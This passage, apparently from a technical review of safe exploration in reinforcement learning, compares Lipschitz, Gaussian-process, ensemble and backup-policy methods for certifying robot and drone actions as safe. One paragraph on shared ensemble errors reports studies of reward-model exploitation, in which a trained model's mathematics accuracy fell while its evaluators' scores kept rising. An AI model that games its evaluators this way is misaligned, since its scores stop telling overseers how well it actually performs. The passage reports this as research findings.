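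Researchers usually combine Lipschitz bounds with Gaussian processes to certify more inputs as safe. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) uses a Lipschitz constant to extend the process's lower bound to neighbouring inputs, as SafeOpt does. The larger certified set is safe only if both the Gaussian-process bound and the constant are valid. A unanimous pair, which certifies an input only when both models do, would need only one of them to be valid.

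### Requiring every sampled model to approve

Requiring the models to be unanimous works if at least one of them is right. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Vignola and colleagues (May 2026), gives conditions under which at least one is very likely to be right. The agent has to learn a policy for a system whose next state is f(state, action) plus noise, where f is unknown. In each episode, the policy's expected total cost must not exceed a limit d.

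Ideally, the algorithm would check a policy against every function f that fits the data, but there are infinitely many. Vignola and colleagues instead draw M random functions from a Gaussian process before learning begins and require the policy to be safe under all of them.

1. *Truncation.* After each episode, it updates the Gaussian process's confidence interval at every state and action. Wherever a sampled function lies outside the interval, the algorithm moves it to the nearest end. If the intervals contain the true f, this can only bring the samples closer to it.
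2. *Safety.* It considers only policies whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under every sampled function.
3. *Exploration.* It also requires the policy to visit states and actions where the Gaussian process is uncertain enough in total.
4. *Choice.* Among the remaining policies, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward and runs it for an episode.

When no safe policy would explore enough, the algorithm drops the exploration requirement and returns the best safe policy it can find.

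The safety margin Δ is necessary because none of the samples is likely to equal f exactly. If one sample is within ζ of f everywhere, the two predict expected costs that differ by at most

Δ = ζ·√n·T²·C/σ.

Here n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps in an episode, C the highest possible cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. A policy that costs at most d − Δ under the close sample therefore costs at most d on the real system. The algorithm cannot identify the close sample, so it applies the reduced limit to all of them.

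The theorem assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that each component of f differs from a known starting model by a function with RKHS norm at most B. It also requires at least one policy whose expected cost is below the limit d by some margin under every function allowed by the initial error bounds. Such policies serve as the safe seed. With enough samples, the probability that every policy the algorithm runs meets the cost limit is at least 1 − 2δ. Because d limits expected cost, a single episode can still exceed it.

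### How many samples the theorem needs

The required number of samples is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n·(B²/2 + φ))).

The *small-ball exponent* φ describes how rarely a random function stays close to zero. For one state variable, a draw from the Gaussian process with its mean removed stays within ζ of zero everywhere with probability exp(−φ), which is about 5 per cent when φ is 3. The term B²/2 allows for the true function being far from the starting model, where draws are rarer. The exponential in the formula is therefore a lower limit on the chance that one sample is close enough, and M is the number of draws needed for the chance that they all miss to be no more than δ.

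With δ = 0.05 and φ = 3, the numbers are as follows.

| State variables | Norm bound B | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 444 |
| 2 | 2 | about 66,000 |
| 1 | 4 | about 179,000 |
| 1 | 10 | about 3 × 10²³ |

Doubling B from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of samples by about 400. At a norm of 10, which Fiedler and colleagues used in their tests of SafeOpt, the number is too large for any computer.

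An exponent of 3 may also be too low, because a long episode requires a very small ζ. Suppose there is one state variable, an episode has 20 steps, the cost per step is at most 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. To keep the margin Δ at 1, ζ must be 0.00025. Random functions seldom stay that close to zero everywhere, so φ is likely to be much higher than 3. A larger ζ reduces the number of samples needed, but the algorithm then has to stay further below the cost limit.

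Vignola and colleagues call the formula a conservative worst case and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice. Their Gaussian-process experiments used 30. In the example with one state variable and B = 2, the formula guarantees only an 18 per cent chance that one of 30 samples is close enough. The experiments therefore test unanimity among sampled models, but not the theorem's guarantee.

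### Tests against the average model

Applying the cost limit only to the models' average prediction saves computing time, but it can miss a danger that one model predicts. Suppose three models predict that a car will stop after 1, 2 and 6 metres, and a wall is 4 metres away. The average of 3 metres looks safe, although the third model predicts a crash.

Vignola and colleagues compared the two approaches on two simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole mounted on a cart. Costs depended on the pendulum's speed and on the cart's distance from the centre. Over five runs of each task, the algorithm with 30 samples met the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. The version that applied the limit only to the Gaussian process's mean violated it on both tasks.

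The main experiments drew new random dynamics at each step, a procedure the theorem does not cover. In a separate comparison, the version with fixed, truncated samples also had no violations. A third version, which drew new functions after every episode, had small violations on the cart-pole task.

They also compared the method with *ActSafe*, an earlier algorithm from 2024 by As and colleagues. ActSafe also guards against plausible dynamics that would be unsafe, but it spends its first episodes only exploring and pursues reward only afterwards. On the pendulum, the sampling method learned a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes. The sampling method pursued reward from the start and needed extra exploration only when the most rewarding policy would not provide enough information.

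For a real remote-controlled race car, the researchers replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. The controller updated its commands 60 times per second, and the model had 45 inputs, including recent measurements to account for delays. Before learning began, they collected 25,000 transitions with a safe but slow policy. The car then had to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. The safety limit on energy lost in collisions allowed light contact.

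Over 75 episodes in each of three runs, the ensemble version earned more reward than the initial policy and kept its average cost within the limit. The version that used only the networks' average cost estimate had higher costs. In simulations of five other tasks, the ensemble version also stayed within its limits across 25 runs per task.

The theorem does not cover these neural networks, because it assumes that one model is within ζ of the true dynamics, and nothing ensures that any of the five trained networks is. The results show that following the most pessimistic network can help, but not how often all five would miss the same danger.

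### Using disagreement as a warning

An ensemble can also show where its predictions may be unreliable. If its networks give different answers for an input, at least one of them must be wrong.

Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use this idea in a safety filter called UPSi. At each step, a learning agent proposes an action. The filter searches for the closest action that begins a safe plan over the next few steps, and the agent carries out that action instead. Each network in the ensemble predicts both the next state and the amount of random noise. For one state variable, the filter calculates

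certainty = s²/(s² + v²),

where s² is the predicted noise variance and v² is the variance of the networks' predictions around their combined prediction. If s² is 0.04 and v² is 0.01, the certainty is 0.8. If the disagreement v² rises to 0.04, the certainty falls to 0.5. The plan may pass only through states and actions whose certainty is above a chosen minimum.

Within that region, UPSi surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid that should contain every state the noise could produce, and requires the whole ellipsoid to meet the safety limits. According to the theorem, these ellipsoids contain every reachable state if the dynamics are smooth, the networks do not underestimate the noise, and their prediction errors are negligible wherever certainty is high. The last condition means that the networks must be accurate wherever they agree. If they all share an error, v² is small, so certainty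 is high even though the ellipsoid is centred on the wrong state.

Frauenknecht and colleagues found that the ellipsoids contained the results of all 100,000 simulations of a cart-pole with known smoothness constants. They then tested the filter during learning, with eight runs each on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with 12 state variables. Agents using the filter had fewer failures than those using an earlier ensemble filter, especially on the cart-pole and the drone, and earned about as much reward as agents without a filter.

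The earlier filter comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024). It assumes that the ensemble's predictions always cover the real system's path, but it has no rule for keeping the agent out of regions where the networks disagree. The comparison suggests such a rule helps. But the tested version of UPSi used simpler formulas for which its formal guarantee doesn't hold, so the guarantee doesn't explain its low failure rate.

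Avoiding disagreement can also stop an agent from finishing its task. *When World Models Lie* (2026) tested UNISafe, a filter that treats unfamiliar situations as unsafe when an ensemble's predictions disagree. On a robot-arm task near a vase, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate after conditions changed, but the robot often stalled. The task was complex, and the networks disagreed so often that the filter kept taking control from the robot's normal policy.

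The networks in an ensemble may agree that an action has a 20 per cent chance of causing a collision, so a check on the predicted risk can catch dangers that a check on disagreement misses. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) presents a method that uses both checks to adjust how cautiously a robot approaches obstacles. The method accepts a new setting only if the ensemble's disagreement is below a limit set by conformal prediction and the predicted risk in the worst cases is low enough. In simulations of ground vehicles and aircraft, this reduced unnecessary caution while keeping collision rates low. But both checks use the same ensemble, so an error that all its networks share can pass both.

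### Taking the highest of four cost estimates

Some ensembles predict future cost directly instead of the system's next state. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) trains four cost critics, which are networks that estimate how much cost an agent will incur after an action. Its shield compares the highest of the four estimates with the agent's remaining cost budget. This rule also requires unanimity, because an action counts as within budget only if all four estimates are.

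The default shield makes an action less likely, but does not forbid it, when the highest critic estimate exceeds the remaining budget. If the remaining budget is 5 and the critics predict 3, 4, 4 and 6, the highest estimate is over budget by 1, so the shield multiplies the action's weight by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The agent may still choose the action, so the shield cannot guarantee safety even if all four critics are accurate.

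Kwon and colleagues added the shield to an existing agent and tested it on five simulated benchmarks with unfamiliar tasks. They report average rewards and costs per episode for three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reward without shield | Reward with shield | Cost without shield | Cost with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| SafetyAnt | 248 | 324 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
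| SafetyHalfCheetah | 253 | 154 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

On the other two benchmarks, which involve navigation, the shielded agent had higher costs during the first one or two episodes and lower average costs afterwards. The shield made the agent much more cautious on SafetyHalfCheetah, where its model also had the largest prediction errors.

These tests compare an agent with and without the whole shield, so they do not isolate the effect of having four critics. Kwon and colleagues isolated that effect in a separate diagnostic. A critic's estimate should be at least the cost of the next step plus the predicted cost of everything after it, and they measured how often this held when they used the highest of the four estimates and when they used the average. It held more often with the highest estimate on three of the five benchmarks, where the largest increase was from 78.6 to 89.8 per cent of steps.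 It held slightly less often on the other two, falling from 93.2 to 89.8 per cent and from 72.8 to 70.5 per cent.

Using the highest estimate raises the predicted cost of later steps as well as that of the current action, which can make this check harder to pass. The shield is always more cautious than it would be with the average, but even the highest estimate can still be too low.

### Why the models make the same mistakes

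Models trained on the same data are missing the same information. If every trial so far has been safe and the safety function has changed slowly, networks with different random starting weights will usually predict that it continues to change slowly. A sudden drop just outside the tested region would not appear in their training data. The networks may also share a design that favours smooth predictions, and a faulty sensor introduces the same errors into the data they all use.

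A simple calculation shows how this affects disagreement. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average of M models then has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M,

and the expected variance among the models' predictions is 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.9, the models typically differ by only about 0.32 from their average, but the average itself is off by about 0.95, however many models there are. A margin of two standard deviations of the disagreement would be about 0.63, which is smaller than the typical error.

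*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes the same point about networks that replace engineering simulations. When the networks in an ensemble learn similar solutions, the ensemble gives a low uncertainty estimate even if their shared prediction is wrong, so engineers have to test whether the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) ran such a test with five networks that predict the results of a robot's actions. When the actions came from policies for the robot's task, larger disagreement between the networks tended to accompany larger errors (rank correlation 0.678). When the actions were random, and so less like the training data, the correlation was almost zero (0.027). This is a serious weakness for safe exploration, because the filter needs the warning most when the agent tries something unfamiliar.

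Shared errors can be common among language models, which are easier to test in large numbers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests and 42 per cent on another. Both rates were at least about twice what chance would produce. More accurate models had more errors in common, so choosing the best models for an ensemble may also make it less diverse.

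In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority often outvoted the models that were right. If a safety ensemble allowed a trial only when every model judged it safe, a single model that recognised a danger could block the trial, but models that wrongly predicted danger would also block many safe trials.

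Optimisation makes shared errors more harmful because it searches for high-scoring inputs and may find ones that every model overrates. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) studied ensembles of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The ensembles reduced the exploitation of scoring errors but did not prevent it when all the members had similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to satisfy several evaluators at once. Its accuracy on mathematics problems improved at first, but with further training it fell while the evaluators' scores kept rising. Similarly, an agent that plans with an ensemble of dynamics models can find a plan that looks safe only because every model is wrong about it.

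Shared errors also remove most of the benefit expected from independent models. Suppose models A, B and C wrongly certify unsafe inputs in 5, 10 and 20 per cent of runs. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in 0.1 per cent of runs. But if a shared problem, such as a worn sensor, makes all three certify the same unsafe input in 4 per cent of runs, they are wrong together at least 40 times as often. Adding more models that rely on the same sensor doesn't reduce that 4 per cent.

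Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the models different sources of information. For example, a Lipschitz bound from conservation of energy does not depend on a neural network's training data. Showing that two such models rarely fail together is still hard, because ruling out a joint error rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent tasks without a joint error.

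## What more must be assumed when the agent moves through states?

When an agent moves through states, its safety depends on an assumption about movement as well as one about the safety function, even if its model never wrongly classifies a state as safe. SafeOpt can jump from one certified pair of drone gains to any other because each flight starts fresh. But a rover has to drive through every place between one location and another, and it may reach a safe place that it cannot leave.

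### When a safe state is a trap

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second each second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. If a wall is 8 metres ahead, the car's present position is safe, but no action can prevent the crash.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* gives the example of a pendulum that can turn only anticlockwise, with an unsafe region somewhere along its path. The agent would have to move the pendulum near the region to find where it begins, and by then the pendulum could not turn back. The paper's guarantee of full exploration excludes such systems.

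A state is *reachable* if the agent can get to it from the states it already uses, passing only through certified states. It is *returnable* if the agent can get back from it to those states, again passing only through certified states. To find the returnable states, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, start with the states the agent may already use. They add every certified state from which one move leads into that set, and repeat this with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add.

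For example, a rover might explore a map of six cells, with A, B and C in a row on a plateau and D, E and F directly below them on a crater floor. It can drive both ways between neighbours in a row and along a ramp between C and F. It can slide from B down to E but cannot climb back, and a cliff separates A from D. The rover starts at A, and its safety model certifies A, B, C and E as safe. After a later reading at C, the model also certifies F.

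| Cell | Way back to A at first | Way back after the reading at C |
|---|---|---|
| B | B–A | B–A |
| C | C–B–A | C–B–A |
| D | not certified | not certified |
| E | none | E–F–C–B–A |
| F | not certified | F–C–B–A |

At first E is safe, but the rover would be trapped there, able only to stay put or drive into a cell that might be unsafe. Once F is certified, the rover has a way out of E and may enter E, although E itself has not changed.

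### SafeMDP and GoOSE

SafeMDP, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause introduced in 2016, adds these checks to SafeOpt. It assumes a finite map on which the agent knows the result of every move but not the safety of every cell. In each round it certifies cells as SafeOpt does, then excludes any that the agent cannot reach or return from. Among the remaining cells that might help to certify new ones, it picks the one whose safety is most uncertain, and the agent moves there through permitted cells to take a reading.

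Every newly permitted cell has a path to the previous permitted set, so every permitted cell has a path back to the seed. If the agent can also travel between any two seed cells, it can get from any permitted cell to any other, so no measurement cuts it off from the rest of the map.

Knowing which moves are possible is as important here as knowing the Lipschitz constant. If the map wrongly shows that the rover can climb from E to B, SafeMDP lets the rover enter E too early and it gets stuck, even though every cell it visited was safe.

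SafeMDP maps everything it can, which wastes time when the agent only needs to reach one place. In 2019 the same three researchers published GoOSE, which explores towards a goal. Another algorithm, which may ignore safety, proposes the goal, and GoOSE determines whether the agent can get there safely.

GoOSE also keeps a second, optimistic set of cells that could still be safe according to their upper bounds. If the goal lies outside this set, GoOSE rejects it and the other algorithm has to propose a new one. If the goal lies inside the set but is not yet certified, GoOSE ranks the uncertified cells by how much they would help the agent reach the goal. It then looks for an expander, in SafeOpt's sense, that could certify a highly ranked cell, and sends the agent to that expander to take a reading.

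### When the agent does not know where its actions lead

Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, drop the assumption of known moves. They place the Lipschitz condition on the transitions, with one constant Lₛ for changes in the state and another, Lₐ, for changes in the action. Write g(s, a) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s. In its simplest form the condition is

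d(g(s, a), g(s', a')) ≤ Lₛ·d(s, s') + Lₐ·d(a, a').

One observed move then limits where similar moves can end. Suppose a robot at position 0 takes an action of strength 1 and lands at 1.0, with Lₛ = 1.2 and Lₐ = 1. From position 0.1, an action of strength 1.1 must land the robot within 1.2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.22 of 1.0, so no further than 1.22. If a drop begins at 1.3, that action is safe. An action of strength 1.2 from the same position could land the robot at 1.32, so it is not allowed to try it.

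SafeMDP's Lipschitz constant limits how dangerous a nearby place can be. Other constants limit where the robot can end up, which helps only if the robot can tell which of those places are safe.

The guarantee is deterministic, but it holds only if the environment has no randomness and both constants are known. The robot must also know how to move around inside its initial safe set, or at least have a safe action at every state there. Bıyık and colleagues note that their algorithm has to explore the whole edge of the safe set, and that the number of states on this edge grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

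The difficulty gets worse when the agent plans several moves ahead. Let eₕ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after h steps, and suppose the model's error in a single step is at most ε. The old error can grow by a factor of L at each step, and the new one adds to it:

eₕ₊₁ ≤ L·eₕ + ε.

With L = 1.5, an initial error of 0.01 can reach about 0.58 after ten steps, even if the model makes no further errors. If the agent starts from a state it knows exactly but each step adds a new error of up to 0.01, the errors accumulate as follows.

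| L per step | Largest error after 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 66 |

A safety margin has to cover this whole error, so for L = 1.5 a twenty-step plan is useful only if the model is extremely accurate. Feedback can greatly reduce the error. If a system multiplies deviations by 1.5 and the controller subtracts 0.7 times each measured deviation, the deviations shrink to 0.8 times their size at each step, and the largest error after ten steps is about 0.045. Frequent replanning from the measured state also keeps predictions short, but the plan must still include the way back to safety.

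*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) uses the same error bound to learn unknown dynamics. The agent keeps a set of plausible models, based on a Gaussian process with a known RKHS norm bound. It follows a plan only if, under every plausible model, the plan is safe and ends in a known safe set. Under at least one model, the plan must also pass through a state where the prediction is very uncertain.

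The true system may never reach that state, but the agent learns something either way. If it arrives nearby, it collects data where the model was uncertain. If it misses by more than the bound allows, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the path the agent took. In the example with L = 1.5 and no noise, a miss of 2 after ten steps would mean that at least one single-step error was greater than 0.01.

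The method works without resets, which matters when nobody can carry the machine back to its starting point. But it assumes that the agent can steer between any two states in the initial safe set under every plausible model.

### What recent methods take as known

Every method needs knowledge of both movement and danger, but the methods divide that knowledge differently. Murali and colleagues and *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* can be compared with two other papers. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) deals with random movement, such as a rover skidding on sand. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which starts from a cautious policy that already works.

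| Method | Movement | Safety or cost | Safe start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murali and colleagues | known exactly | unknown, with a known Lipschitz constant | a set of safe states |
| Shinde and colleagues | known probabilities | unknown, with a bounded RKHS norm | a set the agent can always stay in |
| *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* | known equations | unknown, with a bounded RKHS norm | a set the agent can always stay in |
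| Wendl and colleagues | unknown, with a bounded RKHS norm and a Lipschitz constant | known in the main proof, learned in the experiments | a safe policy |

Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a local average of the readings within a distance λ of each cell. Apart from noise, readings that close can differ from the cell's true value by at most L·λ, so the error margin is L·λ plus a term for the noise. In their test on Martian terrain, L was 0.08, λ was one cell and the noise level was 0.04. By their formula, the margin is 0.19 after four nearby readings and 0.10 after a hundred, and it never falls below 0.08. The program updates each average in constant time, while the time a Gaussian process takes grows with the cube of the number of readings.

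The terrain had 1,600 cells, and slopes above 29 degrees counted as unsafe. The method entered no unsafe cells and used 0.79 seconds of computation. SNO-MDP, an earlier method that uses Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds and entered one unsafe cell. The test used only one map, and the result depends on the choice of L. The safety value was minus the tangent of the slope, so L = 0.08 assumes that level ground takes at least about seven cells to become dangerously steep. A crater rim that steepens that much within two cells would invalidate the certificate.

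When movement is random, it is not enough for the intended destination to be safe. If a rover leaving B for C sometimes slides down to E, Shinde and colleagues allow the move only if E also has a way back. At every state on the way back, some action must have a chance of bringing the rover closer to the safe set and no chance of taking it out of the certified states. The rover may need many attempts, but on a finite map it eventually returns.

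They simulated a ground robot that made its intended move with probability 0.35 and otherwise slipped to one of two neighbouring cells. In 80 trials, their robot always reached its goal and never entered an unsafe state. A version of GoOSE that ignored the slips when it built its safe set failed in 65 per cent of trials. With no failures in 80 trials, the true failure rate could still be up to 3.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

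For continuous positions, Shinde and colleagues dropped the guarantee that the robot would have a way back, because the sets needed for it became too hard to compute. The robot failed in 6.8 per cent of 425 runs, compared with 49.8 per cent for the baseline. In another 23 per cent, it neither failed nor reached the goal. They attributed the failures mainly to unsuitable Gaussian process settings.

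A guarantee that the agent can return to safety also assumes that the safe set will still be there when the agent needs it. A robot arm that pushes through a row of bottles can lose this guarantee, because it moves the bottles and a path that was safe on the way in may be blocked on the way out.

*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* uses a predictive controller, which plans a short path and replans as it goes, to keep a way back to safety. Every plan must end in a state where the agent can remain indefinitely. After each measurement, the controller looks for a new plan, and until it finds one, the agent can follow the rest of the old plan to safety. A car's plan can end at any certified place where the car can stop, so returning to safety may only require braking.

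In 40 simulated runs, a wheeled robot explored everything it could safely reach and never failed. But the researchers drew the obstacle maps at random from a Gaussian process and fixed the confidence multiplier at √3, about 1.7, instead of calculating it from a norm bound. They also gave the variant that used a Lipschitz constant the true constant. The runs are good evidence that the planning works, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the safety assumption is wrong.

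### Starting from a safe policy

SOOPER limits the expected total cost of each episode to a budget d, rather than certifying individual states. It assumes that a cautious policy is available that stays within the budget under every plausible model of the environment. This policy may come from a simulator or old records.

At each step the learning policy proposes an action. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes this action and then follows the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. If the sum is below the budget d, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise the cautious policy chooses the action. Suppose the budget is 5, the cost so far is 2 and later costs are not discounted. The agent would take an action with an estimate of 2.5, because the total is 4.5, but an estimate of 3.4 would bring the total to 5.4, so the cautious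 policy would choose instead.

The cost estimate includes a penalty for states where the dynamics model is uncertain, and in the theorem this penalty can be very large. For example, it is 3,960 times the model's standard deviation when the discount factor is 0.99, there is one state variable, costs are at most 1, the kernel has variance 1, the confidence multiplier is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A model standard deviation of 0.001 at a single step would then add about 4 to the estimated cost.

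SOOPER trains the learning policy inside the model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The learner then receives only the reward that the cautious policy is guaranteed to earn, so it learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely earn more without them.

Wendl and colleagues tested this on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyre obstacles. Over five runs, training roughly doubled the initial policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. The experiment used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Even where the theorem applies, it limits only the expected cost. They list guarantees for particular states, and learning without resets, as open problems.

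### Safe regions with a gap between them

A cautious start also limits what the agent can find. Suppose a drone flies well with controller gains in either of two regions but crashes at every setting between them. If the Lipschitz constant is valid, a certified ball around a safe setting contains no unsafe settings, so neither a single ball nor a chain of overlapping balls can cross the gap. A Gaussian process might in principle certify a setting beyond a narrow gap, but its margin of error usually grows too quickly with distance. Prajapat and colleagues likewise restrict their guarantee to policies that connect to the initial safe ones, because an agent that runs only safe policies cannot discover the others.

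A rover surrounded by unsafe ground cannot safely leave. For a drone's controller, the unsafe gap lies between gain settings rather than places. Flights with good and bad gains may start from the same position, and an engineer can switch gains mid-flight.

GoSafeOpt (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) uses this. It first explores around the seed much as SafeOpt does, and records the states the machine passes through in each safe trial. When this local search can find nothing more, GoSafeOpt tries a setting outside the certified set and monitors the machine's state. If the machine strays too far from the recorded states, GoSafeOpt switches to a backup setting that worked before.

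The rule for switching is another Lipschitz certificate. Suppose a backup's lower bound is 1 above the safety threshold when it starts from a recorded state. Suppose also that its safety value falls by at most 2 per unit of distance from that state, and that the machine moves at most 0.1 between two measurements. The trial may continue while

1 − 2·(distance + 0.1) ≥ 0,

which means up to a distance of 0.4. If the next measurement shows 0.45, the program switches, and the backup's safety value is still at least 0.1 above the threshold. The extra 0.1 in the rule is there because the machine keeps moving until the next measurement.

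If the trial ends without a switch, the new setting is safe and becomes a second seed, where local exploration can start again. GoSafeOpt can therefore reach a separate safe region without a failed trial. The GoSafeOpt paper proves this under its assumptions and also uses the method to tune a robot arm.

Those assumptions include a sensor reading of the full state, a limit on movement between readings, and a Lipschitz constant that bounds how quickly the backup's safety value changes with its starting state. If the true constant is 4 rather than the assumed 2, then at a distance of 0.45 the backup's safety value may be 0.8 below the threshold. The machine then switches to the backup too late and fails under a controller that had never failed before. An unmeasured variable such as speed has the same effect, because a backup that steadies a slow drone may lose control of a fast one in the same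 position.

Wrongly assuming that a backup works does more damage than a slightly wrong certificate does in SafeOpt. SafeOpt tries only settings that its model judges safe, so an error mostly affects trials near the edge of the certified set. GoSafeOpt deliberately tries settings that have no certificate, and the backup is the only protection in those trials. The same applies to SOOPER when the learner is about to exceed its budget, and to methods that rely on an emergency stop working in every state. Success in ordinary operation is weak evidence that such a backup will work during exploration, when it is needed in unusual states. Testing it in those states is also risky because the test may fail.

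## How do the assumptions compare on one problem?

The assumptions are easiest to compare on a problem like the drone's, where the engineer can judge safety from assumptions about the safety function alone, without considering movement between states. Some of the assumptions also imply others.

### From a norm bound to a Lipschitz bound

Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, sets out the basic link. If f has an RKHS norm of at most B, then for any two inputs

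|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ B·√(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x') + k(x', x')).

The square root is the *kernel distance* between x and x'. The inequality follows from a property of the RKHS: f(x) equals the inner product of f with the kernel bump centred on x. So f(x) − f(x') is the inner product of f with the difference between the bumps centred on x and x'. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two norms, and the norm of that difference is the kernel distance.

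Fiedler's paper has plus signs in some places where this formula needs minus signs, which would put every input at a positive distance from itself. Shinde and colleagues, who use the same inequality for their robots, give the correct version.

For the squared exponential kernel, the kernel distance is √(2 − 2exp(−r²/(2ℓ²))), where r is the ordinary distance and ℓ is the length scale. Since 1 − exp(−u) is at most u, the kernel distance is at most r/ℓ, which gives the Lipschitz constant B/ℓ mentioned earlier.

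No smaller constant bounds the slope of every function with norm B, but many of these functions are less steep than the constant allows. For example, a single bump of height 2 has norm 2 and a maximum slope of only 1.21. Fiedler does not settle how much such constants usually overstate the true slope.

Not every kernel implies a Lipschitz constant. With the exponential kernel exp(−r/ℓ), the kernel distance between inputs a small distance r apart is about √(2r/ℓ), which shrinks much more slowly than r. On a bounded interval, this kernel's space contains functions such as |x|^0.7, which is infinitely steep at 0. Fiedler proves that a kernel that is itself Lipschitz ensures only Hölder continuity with exponent 1/2 for the functions in its space. An engineer who chooses a rougher kernel to be careful may therefore lose the Lipschitz constant that a smoother one would imply.

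With the squared exponential kernel, a Lipschitz bound L is a weaker assumption than a norm bound, so a safety proof that uses only L covers more functions. Murali and colleagues cite this as an advantage of their method, which needs no norm bound. Their method also doesn't require a strict limit on the noise, so its guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

### Why a Lipschitz bound does not limit the norm

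Fiedler's paper also contains converse results, but only for whole spaces of functions. If every function in a space has its own norm as a Lipschitz constant, then a bounded kernel for that space must be Lipschitz too. These results don't show that a given function with a known L belongs to the space, and many such functions don't.

Take the distance |x| between a robot at x and a thin post at 0. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. Suppose the engineer has exact readings at −d, 0 and d, and uses the squared exponential kernel with length scale 1. The smoothest function through these three readings has the norm

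√2·d/(1 − exp(−d²)),

and the norm of the true function can't be lower. This is 14.2 for d = 0.1 and 141 for d = 0.01, and it grows without limit as d shrinks. No finite norm bound therefore holds for |x|, although its slope never exceeds 1. Similar corners can appear whenever the safety value is the distance to the nearest of several obstacles.

A function without corners can also have an infinite norm. Random draws from a Gaussian process with this kernel have infinite norms, but they are smooth and so have a finite Lipschitz constant on any bounded interval.

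Tokmak and colleagues argue that RKHS membership is generally not very restrictive, because for many kernels the space contains a function arbitrarily close to any continuous function. But the certificate also requires a number for the norm, and close approximations to a corner have high norms. Any function that stays within 0.001 of |x| has a norm of at least 144, because it must turn almost as sharply as |x| at 0. With a multiplier of 144, an exact reading of 1 certifies a distance of only 0.007.

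### One safe reading under each assumption

Now suppose the threshold is 0 and the only trial, at x = 0, returned an exact safety value of 1. The Gaussian process uses the squared exponential kernel with length scale 1. At distance r from the trial, its mean is exp(−r²/2) and its standard deviation is √(1 − exp(−r²)). With a multiplier of β, the lower bound reaches the threshold at

r = √(ln(1 + 1/β²)).

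| What the engineer assumes | Permitted distance from 0 |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant at most 2 | 0.500 |
| Norm at most 2, ordinary multiplier of 2 | 0.472 |
| Norm at most 2, kernel distance | 0.517 |
| Norm at most 2, sharpest bound | 0.536 |
| Norm at most 4, ordinary multiplier of 4 | 0.246 |
| Norm at most 4, sharpest bound | 0.254 |
| Nearest tried input has the same label | no limit |
| A positive failure rate is acceptable | no limit at first |

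The multiplier of 2 certifies less than the Lipschitz bound, even though the norm assumption behind it is stronger. The reason is that the ordinary error bound, β·σ(x), ignores part of what the reading shows. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, prove a tighter bound for exact readings,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ σ(x)·√(B² − ‖μ‖²),

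where μ is the smoothest function through the readings and ‖μ‖ is its norm. The squared norm works like a budget. Fitting a value of 1 uses up 1 of the 4 units that B = 2 allows, and the remaining 3 units give a multiplier of √3, or 1.73. This certifies a distance of 0.536.

No method can certify a larger region as safe from the same information, because one function with norm exactly 2 equals 1 at the tried input and falls to 0 at distance 0.536. The ordinary multiplier of 2 in effect guards against functions with norms up to √5, about 2.24.

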